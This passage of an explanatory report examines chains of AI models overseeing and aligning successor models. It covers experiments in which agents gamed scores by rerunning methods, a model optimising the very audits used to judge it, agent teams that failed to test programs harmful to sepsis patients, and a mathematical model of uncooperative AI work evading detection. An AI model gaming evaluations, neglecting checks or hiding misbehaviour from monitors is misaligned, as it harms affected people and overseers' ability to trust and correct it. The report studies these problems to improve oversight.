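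Chen and colleagues also tried a single step of the chain. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only some of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the model's score in automated safety audits to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on these same audits, so the 65% may somewhat overstate the model's safety. Still, a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least on problems that developers already know how to measure.

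The experiments with small models also include evidence that looks different when the results are considered together. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities. The reported methods all passed because each drop in the ability to follow instructions was within the margin of error. But this ability fell in all ten cases, which is hard to explain by chance, and in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points.

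Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about each suspected case, so the count leaves out any cheating by its own copies that it failed to detect.

### Agents check less when they work in teams

The calculation with three checkers assumes that each one is as careful as it would be alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents are often less careful in a team. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost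 below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave on other tasks.

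In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. The evidence is weaker because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each program had performed, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

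Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to focus on safety. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought the teams close to single agents in most cases. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks that one agent could do alone, so the single agent was a natural standard for comparison. Alignment research may be too large for one agent to do alone.

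If working in a team raised each checker's miss rate from 10% to 40%, a team of three would miss 6.4% of flaws even if their errors were independent. That is not much better than the 10% that one careful checker would miss working alone.

### Whether problems spread faster than people can fix them

EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of this kind of chain. It divides the work AI systems do to build new AI systems into *cooperative* work, which supports human oversight, and *uncooperative* work, which weakens it. In the model, each kind of work tends to produce more of the same kind, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident.

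A simplified version is closely related to the chain of sound and faulty overseers. Let u be the uncooperative share of the work, k the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and f the share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have found and fixed. Suppose that people now do a negligible part of the work, that both kinds of AI work reproduce equally well, and that every fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work. The uncooperative share of new work is then

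(1 − f)(k(1 − u) + u),

and u settles at

u = (1 − f)k / (f + (1 − f)k).

This is the chance that an overseer late in a long chain is faulty, when α = 1 − (1 − f)k and β = f. If k is 5%, u settles at 31% when developers fix 10% of the problems, 17% when they fix 20%, and 7% when they fix 40%.

In EleutherAI's full model, f can change. More monitoring raises it, but new AI systems bring new ways to fail, and uncooperative systems develop ways to avoid detection. Recovery therefore gets harder as the uncooperative share grows. With EleutherAI's central estimates, this share rises from 5% to about 25%. Here too, changing the initial share, or the mistakes people make at the start, has no effect on where the share settles.

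Tripling monitoring relative to total investment in AI development would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. Fixing known problems about six times as fast would also do this, but even extremely fast fixing could not push the share much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found. EleutherAI acknowledges that the estimates of the rates are very uncertain. The model also treats all misbehaviour as helping to reproduce itself. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5%.

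Monitoring for misbehaviour may not reveal whether the actual path is safe or unsafe. For every safe path that EleutherAI simulated, there was an unsafe path on which observed misbehaviour always stayed within two percentage points of the level on the safe path.

### What the remedies cost

Using different AI models as checkers would help if they had different blind spots. In the example with three checkers, adding a poor checker that misses half of all flaws, including half of those in the blind spot, would reduce the undetected flaws from 5% to 2.5%. Adding seven more checkers like the first three would make almost no difference. But leading models from different companies share many mistakes, and a company that used a competitor's model might have to show that competitor unpublished research.

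Developers can look for shared blind spots by planting errors in research and seeing which ones get through. Carlsmith suggests doing this with subtly bad philosophical arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors while another tries to find them with AI help. Even 100 planted errors can reveal a shared blind spot. If three checkers share a 5% blind spot, there is a 0.6% chance that they will catch all 100 between them, compared with 90% if their misses are independent. However, this works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, and people can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

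Fresh human checks in every generation would bring in information from outside the chain, but they are expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding computing for its experiments. At those rates, one hour of human review for every ten hours of AI work would cost almost four times as much as the agents. The reviewers may also be less independent than they seem, because training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people tend to miss.

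Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new results, so that people have less to read and can check it thoroughly. A second system would test the summary by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. But a summary could pass this test by preserving a wrong conclusion.

EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and testing them again with newer methods, which would show how much the earlier tests had missed. This information would arrive late, possibly after the old model had helped build its successors. Developers could reduce that risk by using older, better-understood models for AI research instead of the newest ones, but this would slow their progress.
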